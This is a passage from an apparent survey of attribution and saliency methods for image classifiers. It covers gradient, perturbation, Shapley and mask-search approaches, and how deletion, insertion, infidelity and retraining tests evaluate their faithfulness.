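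*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) drops the attention weights and keeps only their gradients. At every layer, it averages the patch vectors, feeds the average to the final classifier as if the network ended there, and computes how the class score responds to each attention weight. It then removes negative gradients, averages over heads and layers, and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. The method filters out background patches that attract a lot of attention whatever the class. But after rescaling, the map's values no longer measure changes in the class score, and the classifier was never trained on the intermediate vectors.

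LeGrad's results show that one method can be much better than another at locating objects but score about the same at finding influential patches. Bousselham and colleagues used a model trained on pictures and captions to outline named objects in a varied set of photographs. LeGrad had an overlap score of 48.4, and the next best method, TextSpan, had 9.4. In a deletion test on ImageNet with a model of the same size, LeGrad scored 14.0 and TextSpan scored 14.3.

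### The newest methods compared

LibraGrad, DAVE and HiLRP come from different groups and use different terms, but all three are built on a backward pass that holds attention weights, gates and divisors fixed, with different additions in each.

LibraGrad can correct any method that uses gradients. Libra FullGrad+, the version that performs best in tests, adds up the maps of all layers and the effects of the biases. This counts the score repeatedly, so the total is not conserved. On one model, its deletion score fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the correction for layer normalisation and to 65.2 without the one for attention, so correcting normalisation matters more. Mehri and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from a zero baseline missed the correct total by 6.2 on average over seven models. They trace this to a numerical instability that a fixed number of steps can't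 avoid.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the grid pattern that the square patches leave in many maps. The method rotates the image by up to 20 degrees either way, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates the map back. Averaging 50 such maps makes the grid pattern fade, because the grid does not rotate with the image. As with SmoothGrad, the result describes the network's behaviour on similar images as much as on the image itself.

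Each paper reports a win for its own method, on its own tests:

| Method | Deletion, Mehri and colleagues (higher is better) | Localisation, Wróbel and colleagues (higher is better) | Deletion, Bousselham and colleagues (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 31.3 | – | 23.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.1 | 39.9 | – |
| Chefer, with LRP | – | 55.0 | – |
| Chefer, without LRP | 48.7 | – | 17.7 |
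| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 58.4 | – |
| LeGrad | – | 47.7 | 14.0 |
| Libra FullGrad+ | 64.2 | – | – |
| DAVE | – | 60.2 | – |

The first column averages up to seven large models, and the other two each use one medium-sized transformer. None of the papers tests LibraGrad, LeGrad and DAVE side by side. DAVE's lead over AttnLRP was under two points on this model and about twelve on a more recent one. On a second localisation test with the first model, Chefer's method with LRP beat DAVE by two points. BiCAM, from *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), also beat rollout and LRP in a test that removes all 196 patches one at a time. Its lead over the strongest competing method on ImageNet came from ranking the unimportant patches correctly. When the most important patches were removed first, the other method was slightly ahead.

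Many current transformers lack the simple design that these methods assume. Some restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches between stages, or replace the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations in such models into linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements, and give each type a rule that conserves relevance. Without the added rules, AttnLRP's pixel relevances summed to zero on four of five such models and to three times the score on the fifth. The maps still looked fine, and the brightest pixel fell on the object in 80 to 98 per cent of images.

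The pixel values in HiLRP's maps added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score. The rules conserve the score exactly between the patch vectors, but the γ-rule in the early layers loses part of it. Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for image segments, using only 50 images. On a model with windowed attention, the rank correlation was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. On a model without softmax attention, it was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.19 and 0.28 throughout.

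AttnLRP's failure on these models is easy to catch. A program can sum the relevance at each layer during the same backward pass, and a sudden drop to zero points to the operation that lacks a rule.

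## Hiding parts of the image

Someone who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its scores can still cover part of a picture and see how the score changes. This works without computing gradients or passing relevance through the classifier's layers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods built on this idea. They differ in how they remove a part of the input, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into one number per part.

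### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped and the network predicted "tennis ball", because a ball elsewhere in the picture was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

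The method runs the classifier once per position. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs.

Occlusion misses redundant evidence when the square leaves a copy of it visible. In the three-pixel example, covering one pixel at a time with a black square again gives the map (0, 0, 0.4). Covering x₁ and x₂ together lowers the score to 0.4, which shows that they matter. Larger squares can therefore reveal neighbouring pixels that duplicate each other, but they locate the evidence less precisely, and no small square can cover the wheels at both ends of a car. To find such evidence, a method has to hide several parts at once, in many combinations.

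### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps for images:

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.
2. LIME greys out a random selection of superpixels, runs the classifier, and repeats this many times. It describes each altered picture by a list z, with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one.
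3. It gives each altered picture a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. It picks at most K superpixels, for example ten, and chooses the linear model g that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the user can read them like the weights of a linear classifier.

The width σ has a strong influence on the result. In the three-pixel example with a black fill, D² is simply the number of hidden pixels. Fitting g to all eight combinations gives these coefficients:

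| Width σ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With a narrow width, only pictures with almost nothing hidden affect LIME's fit, so LIME misses redundancy, as occlusion does. A very large width gives the fair division, but LIME's fitted model then predicts 1.65 for the intact picture instead of 1.4.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits. With the large width, it accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in the eight scores. The rest comes from the overlap between x₁ and x₂, which no linear model can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that superpixels can't explain some decisions. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding any one patch reveals little, because the evidence is the tone of the whole picture.

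LIME draws different combinations each time it runs on the same picture, so its coefficients can differ between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues think the weights make the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's width is a rule of thumb, whereas the Shapley value follows from axioms. For n regions, with v(S) the score when only the regions in S are visible, region i gets

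φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i. For x₁ in the three-pixel example, the terms are:

| Already visible | Weight | Added by x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1/6 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/3 | 0 |

The sum is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for x₂, and x₃ gets 0.4 because it adds 0.4 every time.

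Three pixels have eight subsets, but the number doubles with every added region. A picture cut into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵ subsets, and a computer that tests a thousand per second would need more than 35,000 years to test them all. Programs therefore use a sample, most simply by drawing random orderings of the regions, switching the regions on one by one, and averaging what each region adds to the score. Once the scores of the full and the empty picture are known, an ordering of 50 regions takes 49 runs of the classifier. Each ordering splits the full score among the regions, so the averages also add up to the full score, but each region's average is noisy. In a single ordering x₁ gets either 1 or 0, and after 100 orderings its average has a standard error of 0.05.

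Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to Shapley values that explain a model's prediction, and found a way to compute them by regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but weights a picture with k of n regions visible by

π = (n − 1) / (C(n, k)·k·(n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of n. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full picture, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values. With 50 regions, all the pictures with one visible region have a combined weight of 1, while the far more numerous pictures with 25 visible regions have a combined weight of only 0.08. The most informative pictures are therefore nearly empty or nearly full.

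KernelSHAP still has to sample when there are many regions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with averaging over orderings on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100, and found that regression gave much more accurate estimates. Impossibility theorems also restrict what even exact Shapley values can establish about a model.

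### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs neither superpixels nor a linear model. It multiplies the picture by thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the pictures in which that pixel was visible:

S(i) ≈ (1 / (N·E[M])) · Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ)·Mₖ(i), for k = 1 to N

Here Mₖ(i) is the visibility of pixel i in mask k, x ⊙ Mₖ is the masked picture, and E[M] is the average visibility. Masking each pixel independently would require far too many masks and could create fine patterns that mislead classifiers. RISE therefore draws a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly until it is slightly larger than the photograph, and crops it at a random offset. The masks have soft edges, and the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.

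In one example, a network predicted both "sheep" and "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

Only the differences between pixels in a RISE map tell us about their contributions, because even a pixel that the classifier ignores gets the average score over all masks. In the three-pixel example, with each pixel visible half the time, the map is (1.2, 1.2, 1.15), and an ignored fourth pixel would get 0.95. Subtracting from each value the average score of the pictures in which that pixel was hidden gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, with 0 for the ignored pixel. RISE needs many masks because the differences between pixels are small compared with their values. With 100 masks, the random error in the value for x₃ is about 0.06, which is more than the gap of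 0.05 between x₃ and the other two.

### What to put in the gap

Image files have no pixel value that means "missing", so every method has to fill the hidden area with something. This fill is the baseline, and the table gives the Shapley values of the three-pixel example for black, mid-grey and two other fills.

| Fill | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
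| Random brightness, averaged over many draws | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Blurred copy of the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because blurring a uniformly white picture doesn't change it. In a real photograph, a blurred patch keeps its colour and rough shape, so any evidence they provide gets no credit.

A patch of constant colour, whether grey, black or the average colour of the training images, removes everything under it but leaves an outline. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon. Blur avoids the sharp edges, but they found that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred region. A classifier trained without grey patches may also react to the patch itself rather than to the loss of what was under it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* subtracts the average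 effect of hiding similar regions elsewhere, which helps to account for this.

Filling the hidden part with random noise, or with pixels from randomly chosen training images, avoids dependence on one colour but produces combinations that never occur in photographs. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the classifier's output over content that is likely given the visible part, and show that no other way of removing features is consistent with the rules of probability. Lundberg and Lee also define SHAP this way, but in practice they simplify it, first by treating the features as independent and then by replacing the missing ones with their averages.

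Inpainting programs, which fill a region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings, come closest to the ideal for images. However, an inpainting program may replace a dog's eye with another eye, so the score hardly changes and the eye gets no credit even if the classifier relies on it. The result then describes what the region adds to its surroundings rather than how the classifier uses the pixels. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that generative fills give up precise control over what the experimenter removes. A constant colour is less realistic, but its effect on the image is easy to see.

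### Searching for a mask

Random masks waste most of their runs on uninformative combinations. If the classifier's gradients are available, a program can search for a good mask directly. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed this in 2017. Their program gives each pixel a visibility mᵢ between 0 and 1, blends the picture with a fill such as a blurred copy, and adjusts the mask to minimise

f(masked image) + λ·Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + a penalty for ragged masks

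The first term rewards hiding evidence for the class, and the second penalizes every hidden pixel. In 2019 Fong, Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi replaced this trade-off with a fixed area. Their method, Extremal Perturbations, looks for the region of a given size that best supports the class.

A search over sets of pixels can find redundant evidence. In the three-pixel example, the smallest set whose removal brings the score below 1 is x₁ and x₂ together. But a search that follows gradients can still miss it. If the search replaces hidden pixels with black and starts from the intact picture, slightly dimming x₁ or x₂ leaves the score unchanged. The gradient for these pixels then comes only from the penalty for hiding them, so they stay visible. Starting from a mostly hidden picture avoids this.

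SEAMS is the method with which Trędowicz and colleagues search for the smallest mask that preserves a chosen output. It starts with every pixel at a quarter of full visibility. The program stores a free number ℓᵢ for each pixel and converts it into a visibility:

uᵢ = log(1 + exp(ℓᵢ)), then Mᵢ = α·uᵢ / mean(u), capped at 1

Because of the division by the mean, raising one pixel's value lowers all the others. The budget α is adjustable, and the loss includes a penalty of 2α. The masks end up almost entirely black and white, though no rule forces them to.

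The fill is made from two altered copies of the photograph. One is heavily blurred but keeps the general layout. The other, called a distractor, is rotated, swirled, recoloured and partly covered with grey rectangles, so that the search can't rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. At each step, the program also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the blended picture before comparing the network's output with the original output, so a mask has to work under many small changes.

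On ten test photographs, the budgets for preserving the class probability were between 1.0 and 1.7 per cent of the image, and the probability stayed between 0.85 and 0.96 on average, depending on the network. The rest of the picture was blurred, not blank, so this doesn't mean that these pixels are enough by themselves. Trędowicz and colleagues describe their regions as sufficient only in combination with the blurred fill.

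A harder test kept the top 10 per cent of the pixels and filled in the rest by interpolating from their neighbours. On a standard vision transformer, the average class probability was 74 per cent with SEAMS, 56 per cent with DAVE, 51 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 24 per cent with Extremal Perturbations. The test favours SEAMS because it measures almost exactly what SEAMS optimises. But that can't be the only reason SEAMS leads, since Extremal Perturbations also looks for a small region that supports the class.

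SEAMS maps need to be read differently from the others, because an unmarked region may contain strong but redundant evidence. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, the mask may cover one strawberry and leave out the rest, because one is enough to keep the label. The choice between equally good regions also depends partly on chance. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search with a different random start, the two masks for the class probability overlapped by about 61 per cent of their combined area. Masks for two different architectures overlapped by only 13 per cent, so most of the disagreement between architectures comes from the networks.

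### Regions that keep the prediction

SEAMS tries to preserve the output but doesn't promise to succeed. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, set the success rate in advance with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to choose a safe threshold. Their method takes an attribution map from any other method and decides how much of it to show:

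1. For each image in a calibration set, it finds the highest threshold at which the pixels above the threshold, with everything else set to a baseline value, still produce the original label.
2. It chooses one threshold for all future images, low enough for the desired share of calibration images. With 999 images and a rate of 95 per cent, at least 949 of them must have a threshold that is as high or higher.
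3. For a new image, it shows the pixels whose attribution exceeds the chosen threshold.

The size of the region then measures how well the map ranks the pixels. FastSHAP is a network trained to estimate Shapley values in one run. At a rate of 95 per cent, with whole superpixels instead of single pixels, it needed 24 per cent of the image on a set of animal photographs. The plain gradient needed 69 per cent, and KernelSHAP needed 95 per cent, a region so large that it explains little. Lowering the rate to 85 per cent shrank FastSHAP's regions on these photographs to 14 per cent. On a set of flowers with 102 classes, even FastSHAP needed 95 per cent of the image at the 95 per cent rate.

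The regions did not always keep the label as often as guaranteed. With superpixels, the measured rates were mostly between 90 and 100 per cent for a target of 95. With single pixels, they fell as low as 79 per cent on pictures of cats and dogs. One likely reason is that the guarantee assumes showing more pixels never undoes a prediction, but extra pixels may support another class. The rate is also an average over images, so it doesn't measure how reliable the region is for a particular photograph.

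In 2021, Hana Chockler, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun based a different method on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's philosophical theory of causes. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label when the other pixels are masked. To find one, they first measure each pixel's responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the label.

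Suppose the three-pixel classifier gives a label whenever its score is at least 1. Hiding x₁ alone keeps the label, but hiding x₁ after x₂ removes the label, so k = 1 and x₁ has a responsibility of 1/2. x₂ has the same responsibility. No combination of hidden pixels makes x₃ decisive, so its responsibility is 0. The measure assigns responsibility to redundant pixels, and either x₁ or x₂ alone is a minimal explanation.

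Exact responsibility is as impractical to compute as exact Shapley values, so the program estimates it. It divides the picture into a few large regions, tests their combinations, and divides the responsible ones further. It repeats this with other random divisions and averages the results, then adds pixels from most to least responsible until the classifier outputs the label. The final region is small but not necessarily minimal. Like occlusion, and unlike SEAMS, the procedure needs only the classifier's outputs.

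### Cost, noise and when to hide

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) compares methods by how many times they run the classifier to explain one image. The table combines some of the paper's numbers with those from the experiments above.

| Method | Runs per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, with a backward pass |
| P-TAME | 1, after training |
| Sliding square, 64 pixels | 441 |
| Score-CAM | 512 to 768 |
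| LIME | 1,000 |
| SEAMS | 600 to 6,000, with backward passes |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 regions | about 10¹⁵ |

Score-CAM uses the channels of a late layer as masks, so it needs to test only a few hundred masked images. P-TAME, by Ntrougkas and colleagues, moves the computation to an earlier stage by training a small network, once per classifier, to produce masks that keep the prediction. This training uses ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. After that, producing a map takes a single run. As with FastSHAP, the user relies on the trained explainer working well on the image at hand.

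More runs do not always make a better map. On one graphics card, SEAMS took 49 seconds per image with 6,000 runs and 5 seconds with 600, while Integrated Gradients took about a second. In the test that keeps 10 per cent of the pixels, the shorter SEAMS search scored 80 per cent and the longer one 73 per cent on the same 100 images. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels.

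Occlusion gives the same map every time, while those from LIME, sampled Shapley values, RISE and SEAMS vary from run to run. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE's average deletion score on ResNet-50 varied by only 0.0005 over three runs, but averaging over a whole data set hides the noise in single maps. They also show maps with spurious bright spots, which they attribute partly to too few masks. As with random baselines, comparing two maps from different random draws reveals most of this noise.

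The results of Ntrougkas and colleagues only partly support their description of methods that alter the image as more robust and reliable than those based on gradients. They removed pixels, filled the gaps from the surroundings and counted how often the label stayed the same. When they removed the least important pixels first, RISE, which alters the image, did better than Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, on all three networks, though by less than half a percentage point on ResNet-50. When they removed the most important pixels first, where a lower count is better, RISE did better only on ResNet-50. On the vision transformer, the label stayed the same in 37 per cent of cases with RISE and 28 per cent with Grad-CAM.

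Hiding is the natural choice when gradients are unavailable, for example when a company offers its classifier only through an interface or when the classifier contains decision trees. LIME works even if the interface returns only the predicted class, since it can fit its linear model to zeros and ones. Hiding also suits questions about whole objects, such as whether the classifier would give the same diagnosis without the label in the corner of the scan, because removing an object is far too large a change for its effect to be predicted from the gradient.

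Gradients work better for fine detail and for large numbers of images. A RISE map starts from a 7-by-7 grid and a LIME map from superpixels, so neither can show that a classifier relies on the edge of a lesion rather than its centre. Gradient methods are also preferable when no fill makes sense. In an X-ray, black, grey and white all have a medical meaning, so the classifier may respond to any patch of constant colour as it would to a finding.

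## Testing a map by deleting pixels

Hiding pixels can also show whether a map from another method is faithful. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, hiding the highest-ranked ones should lower the classifier's score more than hiding the same number of other pixels. The test works for any map and any classifier, and it doesn't require deciding in advance what the map should look like. Its weakness is that hiding many pixels may confuse the classifier regardless of which ones are hidden.

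### Ranking, removing and recording

Samek and colleagues set out the standard procedure in 2015. It extends pixel flipping, an earlier test in which Bach and colleagues switched two-valued pixels to their opposite value. For colour photographs, the steps are:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their values in the map, highest first.
2. Replace the top region with something uninformative, such as random colours, and record the new score.
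3. Replace the next region as well, record the score again, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drops in score over the steps, and then over many images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the picture after k replacements,

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0 to L

The sooner the score falls, the higher the AOPC.

In the three-pixel example at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so the pixels go in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. The gradient gives (0, 0, 0.4), so they go in the order x₃, x₁, x₂. With black as the replacement, the results are:

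| Pixels deleted | Score, Integrated Gradients order | Score, gradient order | AOPC so far, Integrated Gradients | AOPC so far, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The gradient scores higher if the test stops after one pixel, because deleting x₁ alone changes nothing, but Integrated Gradients scores higher if the test continues to two or three. A random order has an average AOPC of 0.53 over three steps, so even the better map scores only slightly above chance on this tiny image.

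The stopping point matters for real images too. Samek and colleagues stopped early because they cared about the order of the most relevant regions, not the order of the background. In very large images, the first steps need to be examined even more finely. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) adds a deletion curve on a logarithmic scale for gigapixel images because the evidence may cover less than 0.01 per cent of the picture.

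The order for deleting tied pixels is another hidden setting. Many maps contain large areas of exactly zero, and the program has to delete those pixels in some order. Kavak and Wachinger go through tied pixels row by row, which makes that part of the curve depend on the pixels' positions rather than on the map.

### Restoring pixels instead

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores that most papers now report. Each score is the area under a curve, which is the average class probability over all the steps. With the same output, steps and replacement, the deletion area equals the original score minus the AOPC. In the example, the deletion area is 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and 0.85 for the gradient.

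Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels. In the example, restoring x₁ raises the score from 0 to 1.0, whereas deleting x₁ from the full image leaves the score unchanged. Insertion can therefore detect redundant evidence at the first step. The insertion areas are 0.85 for Integrated Gradients and 0.80 for the gradient.

A related test deletes the least relevant regions first, and the score should stay high for as long as possible. *READ* (2026), a paper on video classifiers, points out that this leaves the same regions visible as insertion does. For example, deleting the seven lowest-ranked regions out of ten leaves the same three visible as restoring the top three. The two tests differ only if they use different replacements, as in the many papers that start insertion from a blurred picture but delete to black or grey.

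*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, which bring in secondary evidence early. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are close to the real photograph, while insertion begins far from it. Other papers combine the two areas. *Learn to Rank* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and averages over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the score depend less on any one replacement, but the difference doesn't show which test a map failed.

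Papers also differ in whether a low or a high deletion score counts as good, so comparing published scores requires checking each paper's convention.

### The first large comparison

Samek and colleagues used their procedure to compare sensitivity maps, deconvolution and LRP. They took 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. At each of 100 steps, the program filled a square of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157 per cent of the image, with random colours, altering 15.7 per cent of the image in total. It repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

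LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity maps did worst, and on SUN397 they fell below a random order. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, they were clearly better than random at first. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier's gradients are less meaningful on SUN397 because the photographs differ from those in MIT Places, its training set. They also note that a gradient describes a small change in one particular direction, while the test replaces a whole region with arbitrary colours.

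All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test gave LRP no advantage, because it uses only the order of the regions and not the rule that relevance must add up to the score. They also used two networks that others had trained and did not tune LRP's settings. This defence is fair, but the comparison covered only two rival methods, and neither Integrated Gradients nor Grad-CAM existed yet.

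The AOPC also depends on the pictures and the classifier. The maps beat random order by much less on the two scene collections than on ImageNet, probably because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the AOPC rose as the network trained and became more accurate. A classifier with a higher AOPC therefore doesn't necessarily have more faithful maps.

### Predicting the size of the drop

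Deletion curves use only the map's ranking of pixels. If the map's values represent contributions to the score, removing a set of pixels should also lower the score by about the sum of their values. The faithfulness correlation tests this by drawing many random sets, adding up the map's values in each, recording the actual drop in the score, and computing the correlation between the sums and the drops. Kavak and Wachinger use 100 random sets of 7,526 values each, or 5 per cent of the values in the image. A variant called µFidelity compares the ranks of the sums and drops instead of their sizes.

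The result can depend on how many pixels are removed at a time. In the three-pixel example, removing one pixel at a time gives drops of 0, 0 and 0.4. The gradient map matches these drops exactly, so its correlation is 1. Integrated Gradients gives the largest values to the two pixels whose removal has no effect, so its correlation is −1. Removing two pixels at a time reverses the correlations, to 1 for Integrated Gradients and −1 for the gradient map.

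A correlation stays the same if someone doubles every value in the map. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does penalise values of the wrong size. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, it is

INFD = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the image, φ is the map, and Iᵀφ is the drop that the map predicts. The measure is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. Under this measure, φ is a rate per unit of pixel change, like a gradient. In the three-pixel example, every pixel changes by 1, so the rates equal the contributions.

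Which method has the lower infidelity again depends on how the random change I is chosen. If I blacks out one pixel at a time, the infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. If all eight combinations of blacked-out pixels are equally likely, it is 0.25 for the gradient and 0.125 for Integrated Gradients.

There is also a formula for the map with the lowest possible infidelity:

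φ* = E[I·Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))]

For the eight combinations, the formula gives the map (0.375, 0.375, 0.275), with an infidelity of 0.08. This map gives x₃ only 0.275, even though removing x₃ always lowers the score by 0.4. The formula fits a straight line to a function with an interaction and spreads the unavoidable error over all three pixels. A map with low infidelity therefore predicts well on average, but its value for a single pixel can still be wrong.

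### Lost evidence or damage?

A photograph with grey or noisy patches is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images in the training set. When the classifier's score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the damage to the picture.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much deleting random pixels lowers a classifier's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures with 90 per cent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth still held most of the information about the class, so the original network must have failed largely because it had never seen pictures with so many pixels missing.

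The damage matters more because it differs between maps, depending on the pattern of the holes. Scattered holes disturb the texture of the whole picture, while one compact hole leaves the rest intact. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a classifier of plant diseases, reports deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340 for two kinds of Grad-CAM map and 0.225 for a random order, averaged over 200 images. Lower is better, so the random order scored clearly better than both maps. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread over it, so much of the evidence survives when a compact region is deleted. Random deletion also leaves holes all over the leaf, which may itself impair the classifier. On the insertion test, the Grad-CAM maps scored better than the random order.

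This also happens with images other than leaves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested 14 mapping methods on five convolutional networks and three image collections: ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays. A map of random numbers had an average deletion area of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. The class probability moved in the expected direction in only about 65 per cent of deletion steps. Some of the other steps may be legitimate, since deleting evidence against a class should raise its probability, but a few such rises in a smooth curve would not produce the jagged curves shown in the paper.

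Deleting pixels in random order is therefore a weak control for a map with large smooth regions. A better control would delete regions of the same shape in the wrong places, for example by using the map of a different photograph.

### Retraining on the deleted images

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the damage from the comparison by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

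1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy should mean that those pixels held information it couldn't get from the rest of the image.

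On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, the best-known methods (gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) did no better than a random order, and often worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two related methods did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two worked so well, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

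A faithful map can also fail ROAR. One reason is that ROAR tests a different network. Suppose two parts of a picture carry the same information and the original classifier uses only one of them. A faithful map marks that part, but after its removal the new network learns to use the other one, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the redundancy, but reply that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative for the original network too, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set. That seems the better reading, because the original classifier influences the result only through the maps.

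An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. It has 16 inputs that share a common disturbance, but only four carry a signal about the label. The other 12 are suppressors, and deleting them first quickly ruins the original classifier's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy holds until deletion reaches the informative inputs. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, since the uninformative inputs should rank last. But the original classifier did depend on those inputs, so the test without retraining describes that classifier better.

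ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10 and found that with Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did best. The paper's own method did slightly worse than those two, but caught up once its maps were smoothed, which adds no information about the classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds the same bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor ROAD. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are very similar, so when a speckled map removes scattered pixels, a network can infer them from the pixels around them.

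### Reading the class from the holes

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions in passing that retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey hole in its place. The new network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the perfect map fails the test.

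Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of deleted pixels and z the altered image. Then

I(z; C) = I(C; z | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | z)

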